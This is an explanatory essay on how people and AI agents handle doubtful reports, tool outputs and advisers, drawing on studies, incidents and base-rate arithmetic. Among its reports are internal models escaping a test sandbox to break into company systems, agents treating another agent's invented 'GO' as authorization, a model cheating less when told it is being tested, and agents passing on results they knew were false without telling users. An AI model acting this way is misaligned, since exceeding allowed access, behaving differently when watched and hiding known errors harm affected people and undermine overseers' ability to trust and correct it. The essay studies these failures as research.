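| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These override rates are lower than the 56.4% average for the other 14 models, but they come from a single attempt at each question and are imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from 14% to 55%.

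The most extreme result came from questions about long documents. Seven models received a sub-agent's report in which one decisive sentence was false, and they chose the false answer 94.7% of the time. The models never saw the document and answered only 40% of the questions correctly without the report, so they had little basis for choosing another answer. But the override rate was also high, at 91.9%.

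### Numbers that can't be right

The code experiment is a better test of whether agents check results, because the models could do most of the arithmetic themselves, solving 85% of the 300 problems without a tool. The altered program multiplied or divided every number it printed by a fixed factor, and on half the problems it also reversed the sign. If the correct answer was 50 and the factor was 1.2, it might print 60, 41.7, −60 or −41.7.

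Reversing a number's sign reduced adoption much more than making the error larger did. Among the smaller errors, the agents adopted 56.3% of numbers with the correct sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. Adoption fell only from 35.5% for the smaller errors to 24.5% for the larger ones. The agents could catch a wrong sign without doing any arithmetic, since the product of two positive numbers can't be negative. To catch a wrong magnitude, they needed a rough estimate, which they often seem not to have made or not to have acted on.

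Models differed widely in how often they adopted the tool's errors. GPT-5.4-nano solved 94% of the problems without the tool but adopted 60% of the smaller errors and 55% of the larger ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash was about as good at arithmetic but adopted 8% of the smaller errors and 1% of the larger ones, so arithmetic skill doesn't explain the difference. Muse Glimmer 30B also adopted few errors, about 5% of both sizes, which shows that overreliance on the tool isn't inevitable.

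In arithmetic, the source of the number also mattered. Six models adopted 40.2% of the smaller errors when the code tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the user stated the same numbers in the question. For web search, the two rates were similar (75.4% and 77.4%). However, the arithmetic conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to call. A model without a calculator has to work out the answer itself, which exposes the error in the user's number.

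### Noticing without acting

Many of the agents that passed on a false result had detected a problem with it. Two versions of Qwen3 make available the full reasoning they write before answering, and Yang and colleagues examined the final reasoning in runs where these models adopted a plausible or small error.

| Model and tool | Mentioned a conflict | Stated the correct value | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
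| Qwen3-30B, search | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, search | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, code | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, code | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |

In nearly three quarters of the code runs where Qwen3-30B gave the false number, it had already written the correct one, but it never told the user about the disagreement. The figures for mentioning a conflict are probably too high as a measure of real suspicion, because they include remarks about rounding and formatting. The figures for stating the correct value don't have this problem.

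Across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained planted errors also contained a warning. Most of the warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which gave one in 53% of its search answers. Without Muse Glimmer, the rate was 1.5%. The prompts may have contributed to the low rate, because the search prompt asked for a short final answer in a fixed format and the code prompt told the agent to use the tool. However, both prompts allowed the agent to add a sentence of doubt before its answer.

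For three models, the researchers also trained a simple classifier on the activations just after the code tool returned a number, using only runs in which the agent accepted that number. The classifier separated true numbers from false ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993 to 1.000). This resembles what Lepori and colleagues found for plausibility, but it is weaker evidence that the models represented the number as false, because a classifier can also use surface features, such as an unusual number of decimal places.

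If the models already contain the information, amplifying it might make them act on it. The researchers tested this by taking the average difference between activations on false and true results and adding it to the models' activations. At a low strength, this reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on false results from 23% to 29%, without lowering its accuracy on correct results. The same intervention cut Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on false results from 17% to 7%. At four times the strength, Qwen3-30B got only 10% of problems right even when the tool worked.

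### Instructions, labels and training

The most practical remedy was an instruction to verify any result that conflicted with the agent's knowledge or the task by looking for independent evidence with a different follow-up query. A second instruction was to compare results with what the agent already knew, and a third was to disclose conflicts to the user. In each table cell, the first number is accuracy when the tool was right, and the second is the adoption rate for plausible or small errors.

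| Added instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% / 75.4% | 68.1% / 39.0% | 99.8% / 40.2% |
| Verify | 94.2% / 70.0% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% |
| Compare | 90.9% / 67.6% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 100.0% / 31.2% |
| Disclose | 93.3% / 72.0% | 66.4% / 38.0% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

The instruction to verify caused essentially no loss of accuracy. The instruction to compare reduced adoption more for search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents reject some correct results. For search, nearly all of the resulting loss of accuracy came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The gains were modest. On the same questions with and without the instruction, verifying lowered adoption in search by only 4 percentage points.

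Verifying search results was hard because the researchers had removed the correct answer from every altered result. A second query could make an agent suspicious but could not supply the answer. The code tool's fault would have been easier to detect. A program that multiplies everything by 1.2 prints 2.4 when asked for 1 + 1. An agent that tested its tool on a problem with a known answer would have caught the fault immediately, and could have worked out the factor and corrected for it.

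Warning labels had little effect. Agents told to consider the labels still adopted 70.3% of plausible errors when every search result was labeled low-reliability, compared with 74.9% when every result was labeled high-reliability. Without that instruction, none of the labels had a statistically significant effect.

Further training was no better. The most consistent method showed the model pairs of responses to a false result and rewarded it for preferring the response that did not accept the result. This reduced adoption by 1 to 5 points in three models, but lowered accuracy by up to 1.7 points when results were correct. Training GPT-OSS-20B on successful examples raised its adoption rate by 12 points and lowered its accuracy by 11. Each method used only a few hundred examples, so the results are weak evidence of what a developer could achieve with more data.

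### Advice from someone with an agenda

A tool can return a false result by accident, but other people and agents may have reasons to mislead. In July 2026, internal OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the agents communicated through a message board they had improvised from a package manager. One agent reasoned that it should not attack Hugging Face. Another posted "GO" with an invented six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and ran the code. Someone with the authority to approve an attack would be very unlikely to do so on a board that the agents had made themselves.

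The researchers studied this weakness by giving six models three kinds of task. In one, the model had to find a safe download among real websites, some of which carried malware. In another, it had to pick the best of several online listings and avoid a scam. In the third, it had to choose which of four code changes fixed a security flaw. At each step, GPT-5 acted as an adviser and suggested what to do. The researchers had given it the correct solution and secretly instructed it either to help or to mislead.

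Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Misleading advice cut this by 41 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 20. A model's success without advice correlated only weakly with its success under misleading advice, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The study used only 24 tasks, four of them in web navigation, so results for individual models are rough.

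The researchers then asked the models to rate the suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). The ratings averaged −0.47 for misleading advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could evaluate the plans but failed because of naive trust in the adviser. They suggest that training models to please people may have caused this, though they didn't test it.

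The ratings support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Asking for a rating makes the model evaluate the plan, so the agents could also have failed because they don't usually check advice, whoever gives it. Trust alone doesn't explain one of the results. When the agents were told that the advice might be manipulative and that they should follow it only if they believed it was correct, their success under bad advice rose by 28 points in web navigation and 25 in shopping, but by less than 1 point in the code task.

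Their second remedy, a "vigilance harness", separates judgments the agent would normally make together. One query extracts the suggested action, a second rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third chooses an action as if there had been no advice. The harness then updates λ, its estimate of how useful the adviser is, and takes the adviser's suggestion over the agent's own choice only if λ is greater than τ, the agent's estimated success rate without help. The published averages imply roughly these success rates.

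| Condition | Misleading adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Warning about the adviser | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, the agents did about as well as they had with no adviser at all. It removed most of the harm from bad advice, but also most of the benefit from good advice. The formula explains why. If λ starts at 0.5, one suggestion with a positive rating v changes it to

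λ = 0.5 + 0.25v²

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time alone will follow a suggestion it disagrees with only if v is above 0.89. The average rating for helpful advice, 0.54, raises λ only to 0.57, so the agent will ignore most good advice when a task has only one decision. Over several steps, a helpful adviser can earn more trust, but the agent starts out just as skeptical.

### Tools that turn harmful later

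An attacker can make a tool behave well until the agent trusts it. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built 1,970 test cases around this threat in *Trust No Tool*. The agent tries an unfamiliar tool three times and then proposes a final action. In the harmful cases, the tool does damage only if that action contains a particular combination of settings, such as exporting data with cross-checking turned off. Each harmful case has a safe counterpart with the same task and interface.

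The three trials are a baseline request, a check that the tool returns the right object with a consistent checksum, and a test in a sandbox. The researchers' detector counts the warnings and mismatches from these trials and combines the counts with the settings of the final action. A small language model trained on such cases then decides whether to allow the action. The table also includes d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier for video models. A d′ of 0 means guessing.

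| Detector | Harmful actions blocked | Safe actions rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trained | 95.8% | 5.0% | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 95.4% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tool's history only | 87.2% | 41.1% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, final action only | 95.5% | 89.0% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4, not trained for the task | 77.8% | 80.4% | −0.1 |

GPT-5.4 blocked most harmful actions, but only because it rejected about four fifths of all actions. Another general-purpose language model used as a judge accepted every action, safe or harmful. The Llama results show that neither the tool's history nor the proposed action is enough on its own. For example, an export that is routine with a tool that has behaved consistently may be dangerous with one whose checksums keep changing.

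The comparison with GPT-5.4 favors the trained detectors because they learned from cases built in the same way as the test cases. A simple word-based classifier given the same structured input also did fairly well, blocking 90.9% of harmful actions and rejecting 17.7% of safe ones. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from turning the tool's history into explicit counts of what went wrong. The method also depends on a malicious tool showing some fault in its three trials, because otherwise the detector has only the final action to judge.

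Yan and colleagues found that, on tools outside the training data, their detector still blocked 97.6% of harmful actions but also rejected 25.5% of safe ones.

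## Rejecting observations that are strange but true

On 7 December 1941, two US Army privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were practicing with a mobile radar at Opana on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. At 7:02 they saw a large group of aircraft approaching and reported it to the information center at Fort Shafter, but most of the center's staff had left for breakfast. According to the National Park Service's *Opana Radar Site*, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler received the report and reasoned that the aircraft were American B-17 bombers due that morning. According to DocsTeach, the teaching site of the US National Archives, the center told Lockard to forget what he had seen. The aircraft were Japanese, and at 7:55 they began to bomb Pearl Harbor.

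Petrov made the same kind of judgment four decades later and was right. Both men had an alarming reading, thought of a harmless explanation and found it more likely than an attack. Tyler's explanation was arguably better supported, because American bombers really were on their way, while Petrov only suspected a fault. The radar contact was consistent with a credible harmless scenario, but it was also consistent with an attack, and Tyler didn't look for evidence that could distinguish the two.

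He could have asked how big the contact was. About a dozen bombers were due, and the first Japanese wave had more than 180 aircraft. Checking with a second radar would have been harder, because all the other stations had shut down at 7:00, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*. But there was some time to try, since Lockard and Elliott kept tracking the aircraft until about 7:40, a quarter of an hour before the first bombs fell.

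### Why most flags can be wrong

A monitor that looks for false inputs, like a detector of foreign ones, will raise mostly false alarms if the inputs it looks for are rare enough. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is false, and the monitor catches 99% of false inputs and wrongly flags 1% of true ones. Out of a million inputs, 100 are false, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 true inputs, so only about 1 flag in 100 is correct. A system that deleted every flagged input would lose 101 true inputs for every false one it removed.

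The same monitor looks very different when false inputs are more common.

| Share of inputs that are false | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of true and false items, as in the first row. A monitor can therefore score almost perfectly on one and still raise mostly false alarms when deployed.

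This is bad for trust. If users of the monitor in the last row each checked their first 100 flags, more than a third of them would find that every flag was wrong. They could reasonably stop reading the flags, but they would then miss the few correct ones. Catching every false input would hardly help, because it would add only one correct flag per million inputs. For half the flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 true input in 10,000, a hundred times fewer than it does now.

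Independent evidence can usually solve this problem with fewer resources. Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the first monitor but makes its mistakes independently. If it examined the 10,098 flagged inputs, it would flag 98 of the 99 false ones and about 100 of the 9,999 true ones. About half of the inputs flagged twice would be false, and a third independent check would raise that share to 99%. The second check can be slow and resource-intensive because it only has to examine about 1% of the inputs.

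It also clears about 9,900 inputs, about one of which is false. That is the same rate as before any checking, so the system can treat these inputs as normal again. It could not have done so if it had deleted them when they were first flagged.

The improvement disappears if the two monitors often make the same mistakes. If the second monitor also flags half of the true inputs that the first one wrongly flagged, both will flag about 5,000 true inputs and 98 false ones, so only about 2% of the inputs they both flag are false. Asking the same language model twice may be little better than asking it once.

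### Genuine news that looks invented

Real false-alarm rates can be much higher than 1%. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave four language models recent news passages, one at a time, and asked whether each was fabricated. Some were invented reports, written to sway an AI system that forecasts events.

| Model | Invented passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
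| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| All four together | 98% | 46% |

The models could not look anything up, and all the events were more recent than their training data, so real news was as unfamiliar to them as invented news. If 1 article in 1,000 were invented, only about 1 in 470 flagged articles would be an invented one, at the models' combined flagging rates. A forecasting system that dropped every flagged article would lose between a fifth and two thirds of its real news, depending on the model.

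The models could tell the passages apart to some extent. When the researchers showed them five passages and told them that exactly one was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time. The combined rates in the table also give a d′ of about 2.1, higher than any video model's in the earlier comparison. Much of the problem is therefore the models' threshold for flagging a passage. If their suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width, a stricter threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine passages would still catch about 40% of fabricated ones.

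The threshold also seems to depend heavily on the task. Three of the same models doubted nearly half of the genuine news when asked about fabrication. When they had to make a forecast from invented news, 95% of their explanations relied on the invented event and only 6% questioned it.

Errors in the world model can make true reports look impossible. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) found that a language model judging videos by their content alone was too skeptical of unusual but genuine events. In one case, the model judged a genuine video fake partly because it treated 29 February 2024 as a date that did not exist, although 2024 was a leap year.

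In the same study, the system followed a better procedure when it checked a video claiming that an asteroid had hit the moon. It reasoned that such an impact would be major news worldwide, so it searched for reports. It found only articles about possible future impacts and correctly called the video fake. The lack of coverage was good evidence because the system had looked for coverage.

### The capture that chatbots denied

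On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Venezuela and announced that it had captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flown him out of the country, as Fortune (2026) reported the same day. A few hours later, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *WIRED*, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture, saying such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

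The version of ChatGPT that *WIRED* used was trained on data that ended in September 2024, so its world model was about sixteen months old. In that world model, Maduro was in office and the United States had not invaded Venezuela, which made the report of his capture improbable. But the training data would have contained no record of the capture whether or not it had happened, so the missing record was not evidence either way.

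Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, blames the frozen world model. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disagrees with that emphasis. Both products could search the web, and accurate reports were already available. Because searching is slow and costly, an automatic system decides when to do it. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so CJR concludes that the fault lay in inconsistent decisions about when to search.

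That retest alone isn't conclusive. Marcus tried the question a couple of hours after reading about the error and thought OpenAI had already patched it. If so, the correct answer on 5 January may have come from the patch. However, in a separate test that Republic World (2026) published around the same date, ChatGPT still treated the capture as speculative, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. CJR's explanation fits these mixed answers better than a complete fix does. The old training data still matter, because they led the model to the wrong answer when it didn't search.

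Perplexity's spokesperson told *WIRED* that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR explains that the system then used less computing power on it and may have answered from stale data. If so, a kind of plausibility check caused the error.

A search would have been worthwhile because it could have changed the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with 2024 knowledge gives the capture a probability of 1%, and that a search has a 95% chance of finding reports from several major news organizations if the capture happened and a 0.1% chance if it didn't. Finding the reports multiplies the odds by 950, which raises the probability from 1% to 91%. Finding nothing lowers it to about 1 in 2,000. Without a search, the probability stays at 1%, however confidently the model denies the capture.

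The factor is large only if the reports are independent and genuine. The experiments with altered search results showed that agents often accept a plausible falsehood that a search returns. But searching seems to help with deliberate falsehoods on the real web. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots were better than traditional search engines at avoiding repeating false claims spread by governments. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, though they still disputed the claims most of the time. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots with web search were a "good way for users to start to investigate these issues".

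### Which year a model acts as if it is

A model that knew today's date could at least work out how much it had missed. Developers often put the date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this changes a model's behavior.

The researchers used two methods to measure which year the model takes to be the current one. They asked it directly, and they tested its choice of verb tense. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was", and given a future year, it should continue with "will" or something similar. The researchers tried successive years and took the model's current year to be the first for which present and future verbs were more probable than past ones.

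In 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the year inferred from verb tense was, on average, within about ten months of the end of the training data. Models learn to answer the direct question later. Before instruction training, the answers of one small model, OLMo2-1B, averaged 2011 and varied by about 15 years with the wording of the question. After instruction training, it answered 2023 every time.

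The researchers then tested a version of OLMo2-1B that they had trained with a system prompt stating the year. They gave it every year from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. It repeated the given year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. Whichever year it was given, its tenses implied a present between 2019 and 2030.

Larger models did somewhat better, but not reliably. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year they had been given, but the 9B model's tenses matched that year in only 1% of cases and the 27B model's in 53%. Editing a model's weights could change either the year it stated or the year its tenses implied, but no edit changed both. The researchers traced the computations inside OLMo2-7B and found that it produced the tense-based year much as it recalls a fact. They found no single consistent mechanism behind the stated year.

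The study shows that a model can state the correct date while other parts of its behavior still follow the old one, so a developer who adds the date to a prompt can't assume that the model will treat its knowledge as out of date. Telling the model to search whenever a question concerns recent events is a more direct remedy. The study doesn't show that a mistaken sense of the date caused the Maduro denials. Its models were fairly small, and choosing a verb is very different from judging a news report.

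### When a model suspects a test

Language models already perform one kind of plausibility check unprompted. They sometimes infer from odd details that a situation is staged, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2024, Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus could find a sentence planted in a long text. The model wrote that the sentence might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". It had recognized that the sentence was out of place and thought of a reason someone might have put it there. Like Petrov, it made an inference about someone's intent, in this case the tester's.

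The inference is often correct. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall (0.5 would mean guessing) and 0.95 for transcripts in which the model acted as an agent. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) with newer material and 12 models. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

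Models also mention their suspicions during safety tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers it thought they were testing it, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic called this an "urgent sign that our evaluation scenarios need to be made more realistic". Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its awareness of the tests.

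Anthropic's latest figures come from automated audits in which an AI investigator examines a model's internal activity and a second model scores whether the audited model's suspicion of being tested influenced an actual choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports such an influence in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or by how much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that readers should interpret the absence of observed failures in light of its findings on evaluation awareness.

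Every audit transcript comes from a test, so the 43% includes only correct suspicions and doesn't measure how often the model mistakes real use for a test. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment in *EvalDetectBench* in which six models judged real coding sessions that users had published. About half of their answers called these sessions evaluations. The rate of spontaneous mistakes is probably lower, because the questions mentioned evaluation or the purpose of the conversation, which may have made the models suspicious. The models were also reading transcripts rather than taking part in the sessions.

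Some of the clues the six models used had nothing to do with whether a session was real. All six were less suspicious of sessions in which Claude Opus 4.5 had written the assistant's replies. Every session was genuine, but overall, which model wrote the replies explained 11% of the variation in the answers.

The base-rate arithmetic applies here too. On some benchmarks, three of the strongest models correctly answered "evaluation" more than 83% of the time. Suppose a model gave that answer for 83% of tests and 50% of real conversations, and 1 conversation in 1,000 was a test. Only about 1 in 600 of its "evaluation" answers would be right. This is a rough illustration, because the two rates come from different questions and models. Still, a model that saw mostly real users would need much stronger clues before concluding that a user was a tester.

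Models can change their behavior when they believe a situation is staged, so a mistaken belief could have real consequences. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task, but in 7% when one added sentence identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from one artificial task. Fable 5.2 behaved better in this case, but Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse if it believes its actions have no consequences.

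Anthropic's published principles for Claude address this risk. They allow the model to mention that it suspects a test, but call it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". The suspicion may well be correct, but if it is wrong, the model has still treated a real person's files or money with care.

### Keeping the doubtful report

The same rule works for reports and sensor readings. A failed plausibility check is a reason to lower confidence in an observation and look for evidence that would distinguish the remaining scenarios. It is rarely a good reason to delete the observation, because later evidence may make it credible.

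Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and each independent report of it is 20 times as likely if the event happened as if it didn't.

| Independent reports received | Probability, keeping every report | Probability, deleting each report below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 44% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 94% | 0.01% |

After the first report, the event is still very unlikely, and a system that keeps the report should doubt that the event is real. After the fourth, the event is very probably real. But a system that deletes every report that leaves the event's probability below 1% starts again from 1 in 10,000 each time. Each deletion will look reasonable on its own, but the system will never believe the event is real, even after a thousand reports.

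A system that keeps every report may count the same evidence more than once, because the reports may share a source. If four news sites copied the same invented article, they count as one report, so the probability should stay at 0.2%. The system therefore has to store where each report came from as well as what it claimed. It can then also correct itself if the source later proves unreliable.

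## From doubt to action: what people and machines do with a warning they should question

A doubt about a report is useful only if it changes what someone does next. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The military already had the correct information about the target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a newspaper account of the investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst had left a note saying the target was a school, but others missed it, and the military's systems did not exchange information. Critics at first suspected AI, but the former officials and other sources cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blame people.

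Someone who receives a doubtful warning can pass it on unchanged, pass it on with a note about the doubt, wait, look for another source, or refuse to act on it. Petrov reported the alarm as a malfunction, so his superiors received the doubt along with the warning. Lieutenant Tyler at Pearl Harbor refused to act on his. Most of the AI agents that noticed a conflict between a tool's result and their own knowledge passed on the false result without mentioning the conflict. This is usually the worst choice, because adding a sentence of doubt takes almost no effort. Waiting or looking for another source can do serious harm, depending on how much time is left.

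### How long to wait

It makes sense to wait for evidence while the expected loss that the evidence would avoid is greater than the expected cost of the delay. To compare the two, let p be the probability that the alarm is real. Let F be the loss from acting on a false alarm, R the loss from ignoring a real one, and D the extra loss from responding late to a real one. The new evidence confirms a real alarm with probability s and wrongly confirms a false one with probability f. The expected losses are then

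act now: (1 − p)F

ignore the alarm: pR

wait, then follow the evidence: p(1 − s)R + (1 − p)fF + psD

In the last line, the first two terms are the mistakes that remain after the evidence arrives, and psD is the expected cost of delay. Waiting is the best choice while

min[(1 − p)F, pR] − [p(1 − s)R + (1 − p)fF] > psD

Suppose a warning like the one in 1983 has Petrov's own odds of 50-50. To favor launching, we can assume that failing to answer a real attack would be as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake, so F and R are both 100. As in the earlier example, radar would confirm a real attack 90% of the time and a false one 0.1% of the time. If D, the loss from responding late to a real attack, is 20, waiting for radar has an expected loss of 14, compared with 50 for either launching at once or ignoring the alarm. Waiting remains the best choice until D reaches about 99.9, when a late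 response would be almost worthless.

There was probably enough time to wait, since a radar warning might have left the leadership about fifteen minutes, though Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* puts the total time to impact in 1983 at perhaps 20 minutes. An attack on the leadership is the difficult case, because the people who would order a response might die while they waited. D is then close to R, and waiting is little better than ignoring the alarm. A system such as Perimeter lowers D by letting the forces respond after the leaders are dead, so the leaders do not have to respond immediately, although a semi-automatic launch system can also make mistakes.

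The formula also assumes that the evidence is strong enough to decide the matter. In the earlier example of an ordinary shift, the odds of an attack were 1 to 2,000. A radar report would raise the probability of an attack to about 31%, so launching would still be wrong, and the officer would need further confirmation.

A collision alarm leaves far less time. Suppose a car is traveling at 30 meters per second when a sensor detects a stopped vehicle 60 meters ahead, two seconds away. Braking hard, at 8 meters per second squared, the car needs 56 meters to stop, so it will barely avoid a crash if it brakes at once. If it first waits half a second for another sensor's reading, it will hit the vehicle at about 13 meters per second, with a fifth of its original kinetic energy.

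Suppose that only one such alarm in ten is real and that the second sensor is perfect. Suppose also that a crash at full speed counts as 100 and that damage is proportional to energy, so half a second's delay gives a D of 20. Braking for nothing is a nuisance on an empty road (F = 1) but dangerous with a truck close behind (F = 10).

| Expected loss | Launch warning | Collision alarm, empty road | Collision alarm, truck behind |
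|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 50 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Ignore the alarm | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for evidence | 14 | 2 | 2 |

The car should brake immediately on the empty road, even though the alarm is probably false, but it should wait the half second when the truck is behind it. It can't wait two seconds for a language model to answer, so its designers have to settle most of the doubt in advance by choosing how strong an alarm must be to trigger the brakes.

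A partial, reversible response can be better than any of these. The car can brake gently while it checks. American bomber crews did something similar in June 1980 when they started their engines but stayed on the ground. But Tao points out in *AI-nuclear integration* that an opponent who sees nuclear forces go on alert for no apparent reason may read it as hostile intent and put its own forces on alert. The first side could then take that response as confirmation of the original false alarm.

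### An AI adviser and 25 calm indicators

The rule is useful only to someone who judges the evidence independently of the alarm. In a 2024 undergraduate thesis, Tao tested whether people do this in a situation modeled on Petrov's. To test for automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's advice, Tao made the advice contradict the evidence that participants could see.

The 113 participants went through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had 105 seconds to estimate the probability of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike. The first four crises were practice rounds, and after each one participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group had no adviser. The other two saw risk assessments from an adviser presented as a language model trained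 on military data, though Tao controlled what it said. For one of these groups, the adviser was reliable in all four practice rounds. For the other, it once gave a clearly unreasonable assessment, rating the risk as high in a calm situation.

In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked calm, but the adviser gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended striking first. Of the participants whose adviser had always been reliable, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those with no adviser and 9.1% of those who had seen the adviser fail.

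These percentages match 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44, for a total of 113 people. The difference between the first two groups comes from about eight people, and its rough 95% interval is 5 to 41 percentage points. The adviser probably increased launches, but the experiment measures the size of the increase only roughly.

The participants had little reason to trust the adviser over the indicators. Its assessment used only the same 25 indicators, so it added no independent evidence. An adviser guessing at random would also get four yes-or-no forecasts right one time in 16. But the time limit allowed about four seconds per indicator, and people in a hurry naturally rely on a summary.

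Tao recommends training operators with simulated failures, since one failure seems to have removed the bias. That is sensible, but the failure may have worked by making people ignore the adviser altogether. People who had seen the adviser fail gave risk estimates that did not differ significantly from those of people with no adviser. The reported tests don't include a case where the adviser correctly warns of an attack that the indicators missed, so the study doesn't show whether such training would also lead operators to dismiss a true alarm.

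Tao ran the same survey on two language models, ten times in each condition. With no adviser, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With the reliable adviser, GPT-4 launched in 40% of runs and GPT-3.5 in 90%. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the adviser and wrote that the early-warning data themselves looked dangerous. Someone who read those explanations would have concluded that GPT-3.5 and the adviser had found the same threat independently, when GPT-3.5 had copied the adviser.

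These rates are a poor guide to current systems because both models are obsolete and ten runs give only a rough estimate. Tao also did not vary the prompts. The experiments with misleading advisers showed the same general weakness in newer models, but those tasks involved websites and code rather than missile warnings.

The human results have limits too. Most participants (68%) reported no significant relevant expertise, and the conclusion depends on a single test crisis. The study also had no group with a human adviser, so we can't tell whether participants placed special trust in the machine or would have followed a confident colleague just as often.

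Tao gives reasons why the bias could be weaker or stronger in a real crisis. Leaders might think harder when the stakes are real, and they may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under more stress and face thousands of indicators instead of 25, and their adviser might have worked well for years instead of four rounds. That long record of success seems the most worrying difference, because it makes a failure harder to imagine. Petrov knew Oko's shortcomings from working on its software, so he was more like the group that had seen the adviser fail.

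There is more recent evidence that people defer to language models in ordinary use. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found people spending less and less time checking the models' answers. They relied on a model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Military officials believed the report and prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two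 said military aircraft were already in the air.

Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war".

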